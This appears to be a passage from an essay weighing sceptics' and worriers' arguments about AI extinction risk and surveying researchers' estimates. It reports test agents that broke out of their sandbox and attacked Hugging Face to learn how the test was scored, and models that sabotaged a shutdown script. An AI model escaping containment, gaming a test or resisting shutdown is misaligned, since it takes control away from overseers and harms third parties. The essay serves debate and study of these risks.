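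The largest test of the sceptics' premises came in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, an article on the Czech technology site SMARTmania, reports that METR and another research group found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. They were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored so that they could beat it. *Bloomberg*, Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article, reports that OpenAI's researchers had not known it was happening and that other AI companies soon disclosed similar incidents.

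LeCun had told Russell in 2019 that a machine becomes a threat only if somebody designs it as one. Nobody designed these agents to attack a company. They did it because it helped with the task, which is roughly what instrumental convergence predicts on a small scale. The attack also seems to weaken Ng's belief that a clever enough machine would know better, unless the agents were not yet clever enough. It is mixed evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's view. As they would expect, it happened during a test, before anyone had trusted the agents with anything important, but it still reached a real company.

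A sceptic can reasonably answer that the July attack was a security failure, that people stopped it, and that agents trying to cheat on an exam are a long way from agents trying to survive. In *AI could possibly end humanity*, a *New York Times* article from September 2026, Broad and Metz point out that companies can still switch off systems that go wrong. They quote Oren Etzioni, who surveyed his colleagues about superintelligence in 2016, as saying "We are very far away." He would worry much more about a virus escaping from a laboratory than about an AI escaping. His quoted remarks don't mention the July attack, though he may have said more than the newspaper printed.

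Other sceptics were more specific that month. Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* put the question to Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning who also has a doctorate in microbiology. He doubted that an AI could wipe people out with a disease. He compared making a pathogen to building a Lego model without instructions, where the order, the temperature and the surroundings all have to be right or the model collapses. This is a serious objection, and it challenges an assumption that people worried about AI often pass over, that a machine with bad aims could carry them out. Thomas Larsen of AI Futures replied that a machine could trick a person into doing the laboratory work, since people already ask AI systems which experiments to run. That would get the work done by human hands, but the biology would be just as difficult.

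Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told Scripps News that scientific claims have to be falsifiable and that predictions of extinction are not. Nobody can test the whole prediction, because nobody would survive to report that it was right. But researchers can test parts of it, such as whether agents will break rules to finish a task, and the results could have contradicted the prediction.

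Researchers worried about catastrophe also had a newer argument that September, when Hinton, Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and others published a paper on the intelligence explosion that Good had proposed in 1965. Xing's and Khlaaf's objections do not address it, and Etzioni's addresses only the timing. The most directly relevant sceptical argument is still Chollet's from 2017, that every improvement leaves some other bottleneck. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), a paper from October, makes a similar point about existing systems. Some programs, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, can already propose and test changes to themselves, including changes that make them better at changing themselves, but the paper notes that this does not by itself demonstrate a self-sustaining acceleration.

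Suppose the first round of self-improvement makes a system 10 points better on some scale, and each later round brings *r* times the gain of the one before. If *r* is 0.5, the gains are 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, and they never add up to more than 20 points. If *r* is 1.1, they grow without limit. After the first round or two, the two systems could look much alike. Both the sceptics and those who are worried therefore need measurements of *r*, including any sceptic who settled the question in 2017 by assuming that *r* is small. Those measurements will come mostly from inside the companies.

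### Are the concerns being waved aside?

If Anyone Builds It, where Yudkowsky and Soares complain about the missing counterarguments, names only LeCun and Ng as dissenters. They are famous but are not the critics with the most careful case. Applying the four questions to the post-2023 sceptics gives a mixed answer:

| Critic | Premise the critic doubts | Names the argument | States it acceptably | Answers a premise | Answers earlier replies |
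|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ng, 2023 | Clever machines would pursue terrible aims | Partly | Partly | Yes | No |
| LeCun, since 2023 | Engineers would fail to build in safeguards | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Mitchell, 2023 | A brilliant machine could lack common sense | Yes | Mostly | Yes | No |
| Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024 | Anyone can estimate the risk | Yes | Yes | No, only the numbers | Yes |
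| Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025 | People would hand over power quickly | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Yes |
| Etzioni, in Broad and Metz | The danger is near | No | No | No, only the timing | No |
| Khlaaf, in Scripps News | Science can assess the claim | No | No | No, only the standard of proof | No |
| Xing, in Scripps News | A machine could make the weapon | Partly | Partly | Yes, on capability | No |
| Guerrero-Saade, in Gulf News | None in particular | No | No | No | No |

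Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on an OpenAI advisory council, called the doomsday arguments "sci-fi" that appeals to childish thinking and helps the laboratories recruit. He fits the charge of dismissing the arguments without examining them. Narayanan and Kapoor plainly don't, since they answered the arguments at length and then worked with their opponents to identify what they still disagreed about. LeCun is somewhere in between. He can state the argument and has answered it, but his best answers are several years old, and since then he has more often answered journalists with a joke. The table is also a little unfair to the people in its lower half, because they were answering reporters, while most of those in the upper half had their own space to make their case.

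Yudkowsky and Soares also think that a field this divided must be as immature as alchemy. They contrast it with the Manhattan Project, where practically every scientist would have agreed that a thermonuclear war could be a global catastrophe. But that agreement would have been about what the weapons would do if countries used them. The matching question about AI is whether a hostile superintelligence would be dangerous, and LeCun would presumably say yes. He and Hinton disagree about whether anyone will build a hostile one. The inference that the field is immature is sounder than the comparison, since researchers who understood how their systems form goals could hardly disagree so much about them.

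### Whether the worried have changed their minds

People worried about AI catastrophe also have a default attitude if they update only on evidence in their favour, and some evidence since 2023 has gone against them. In October of that year Matthew Barnett, then a researcher at the forecasting organisation Epoch, argued that GPT-4 could judge right and wrong about as well as most people. He thought MIRI's writers should therefore admit that getting human values into a machine had proved easier than they had expected. Yudkowsky and others answered that they had always expected machines to be able to make such judgements, and that the difficulty was making a machine care about right and wrong. MIRI had indeed told Davis the same thing. Still, stories about machines that fatally misread a simple instruction had done much to persuade people of the risk, and language models have made those stories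 less plausible.

Planned Obsolescence concedes that the present world is extremely far from the sudden arrival of superintelligence considered in much of the speculative writing of ten or fifteen years ago. Powerful AI has arrived gradually and in public, which gives people more chance to notice mistakes. But the same post notes that people once debated whether anyone would build AI agents, connect them to the internet or let them run without supervision, and companies have since done all three.

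The most impressive example comes from Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind who is worried about AI risk and tested his own side's evidence. In 2025 Palisade Research, a non-profit group that publicises AI risk, reported that some OpenAI models sabotaged a script meant to shut them down, occasionally even after being told to allow the shutdown. Nanda and a colleague found that the models they tested complied once the instructions made clear that the shutdown took priority over the task. They concluded that the models had been confused about what people wanted and had shown no wish to survive. Palisade later reported that some models still resisted under clearer instructions. Nanda has not become a sceptic. SMARTmania reports that he puts the chance of human extinction at 10% or more, a figure he calls absurdly high.

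Overall estimates have mostly gone up. Paul Christiano, who had long argued that AI would develop gradually, put the chance of an AI takeover at 22% in 2023. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quotes him as now seeing a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". He is responding to events, and what is new is how soon he thinks this could happen. The L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) cites the 700 agents as partly what worried people had long feared, and reports that Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%.

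Rising estimates of risk are a bad sign only if no evidence could have lowered them. During 2025, when progress was slower than in his scenario, Kokotajlo moved his expected date for very powerful AI a year or two later. That update concerned speed, though, and it is harder to find a prominent worried researcher who lowered their probability of catastrophe because of a reassuring experiment.

The estimates also measure different things. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* cites a statement in which Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, gave about 50% without a time limit. It also includes Marcus Williams of OpenAI, who reportedly gave 70% within three years if nobody regulates AI or slows it down. *If Anyone Builds It* reports Hinton's independent assessment as above 50%, while NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports that he called a 10% chance within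 about a decade not unreasonable. He has explained that he lowers his public figure because other people he respects are less worried. Lewis wanted people to keep both an independent estimate and one adjusted for others' views, and Hinton is one of the few experts who have made both public.

Irving's and Nanda's estimates come from a series of video interviews that Palisade made with current and former employees of the leading laboratories. Palisade acknowledges that the sample is unrepresentative, because it approached its own contacts and safety researchers are over-represented. When SMARTmania wrote about the series, Palisade had released 12 of the 22 interviews it had filmed. In one of those released, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind advised viewers to be suspicious of her because a laboratory pays her salary.

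### The rest of the field

Hardly any machine-learning researchers have joined this argument in public, on either side. The 2023 survey asked respondents how much thought they had given to smarter-than-human machines, and the *FAQ* from AI Impacts lists the examples that went with each answer. "A lot" meant "I have thought enough to have my own views on the topic", "a moderate amount" meant reading something about it now and again, and "very little" meant not remembering having thought about it. About 40% chose "a lot" or more, so about 60%, by their own account, had not thought enough to have their own views, yet at least 95% of respondents answered the questions about extinction. These figures are probably the closest thing to a direct count of default attitudes in the field.

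AI Impacts ran its fourth survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* sums up the results as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". SMARTmania reports that 1,489 people answered the question about extinction or permanent disempowerment, and that their median answer was 10% and the mean 18%.

Most of the median's rise from 5% to 10% comes from rounding. The 1,489 answers cover 94% of the respondents, so they seem to combine several wordings of the question. Combining the three 2023 wordings in the same way gives a mean of about 16.6%, with 47% of people answering 10% or more. The mean therefore rose by less than two points, and the median doubled because the share answering at least 10% rose slightly, to more than half.

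The spread of answers is more informative. Hanania points out in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of the researchers answered 1% or less and another quarter 25% or more. He concludes that the field can't agree on anything, so an outsider has no consensus to follow. He is right that there is no consensus, but three-quarters of the researchers gave at least 1%, and few people would board an aircraft with a 1% chance of crashing.

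Only about a tenth of the people AI Impacts contacted replied, down from 21% in 2016. A reader of Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) had already objected that researchers who see no danger may never open such a survey. AI Impacts replies in the *FAQ* that about 95% of those who start the survey finish it, and that respondents who had barely thought about the subject gave the same median in 2023 as the whole sample, 5%. The matching medians rule out activists as the source of that figure, but they also mean that it did not come from studying the subject.

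The Forecasting Research Institute pays a standing panel of AI experts, along with superforecasters, to answer the same kinds of question repeatedly, so that it can score their forecasts as results come in. In the spring of 2026 the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that general AI exists. Assuming that happens, the experts' median estimate of the year was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047.

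In 2025, critics objected to how the institute worded such questions. One question asked what percentage of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that a slow, a moderate or a rapid scenario best matched the state of AI. The average answer for "rapid" was 23%, which the institute reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress. But someone who thought rapid progress impossible could still answer 23% if they believed that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid" whatever happened. A member of the institute's staff accepted the correction. The critics also complained that even the slow scenario described very capable AI. Defenders replied that someone who expected little progress could still choose it, since it would be the closest match if progress stalled.

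*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* surveyed a different group, 272 experts on AI risk, of whom 269 had at least two years' experience in the subject. Only 46% listed AI pursuing its own goals among their areas of expertise, so most were specialists in other dangers, such as opaque systems. This appears to be the survey that NDTV describes, in which the experts saw a 10% chance that, without more safeguards, AI would cause a million deaths or 100 billion dollars of losses within five years, a much lower threshold than AI catastrophe.

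There is little evidence from after the summer of 2026. *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, an article on the Romanian site Playtech, describes a poll of 103 AI researchers that the publication Cybernews ran from 1 to 9 October. About 30% thought it very plausible that a self-improving system would be a major risk to humanity within five years, another third thought it somewhat plausible, and 8% ruled it out. Almost half still expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run. In *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, Sandle (2026) reported in November that more than half of the researchers in a new survey, possibly the Cybernews poll, wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI.

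The Cybernews poll had 103 respondents, so each percentage could easily be off by eight or nine points. The answers also show signs of the haste that AI Impacts found. In the poll, 22.3% said that human-level general AI already exists, but only 19.4% said that current methods are enough to produce it, so at least three people said that it exists without saying that current methods could produce it.

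A large survey could show whether the July attack changed most AI researchers' views, but AI Impacts finished collecting answers for its latest survey about a year and a half before the attack.
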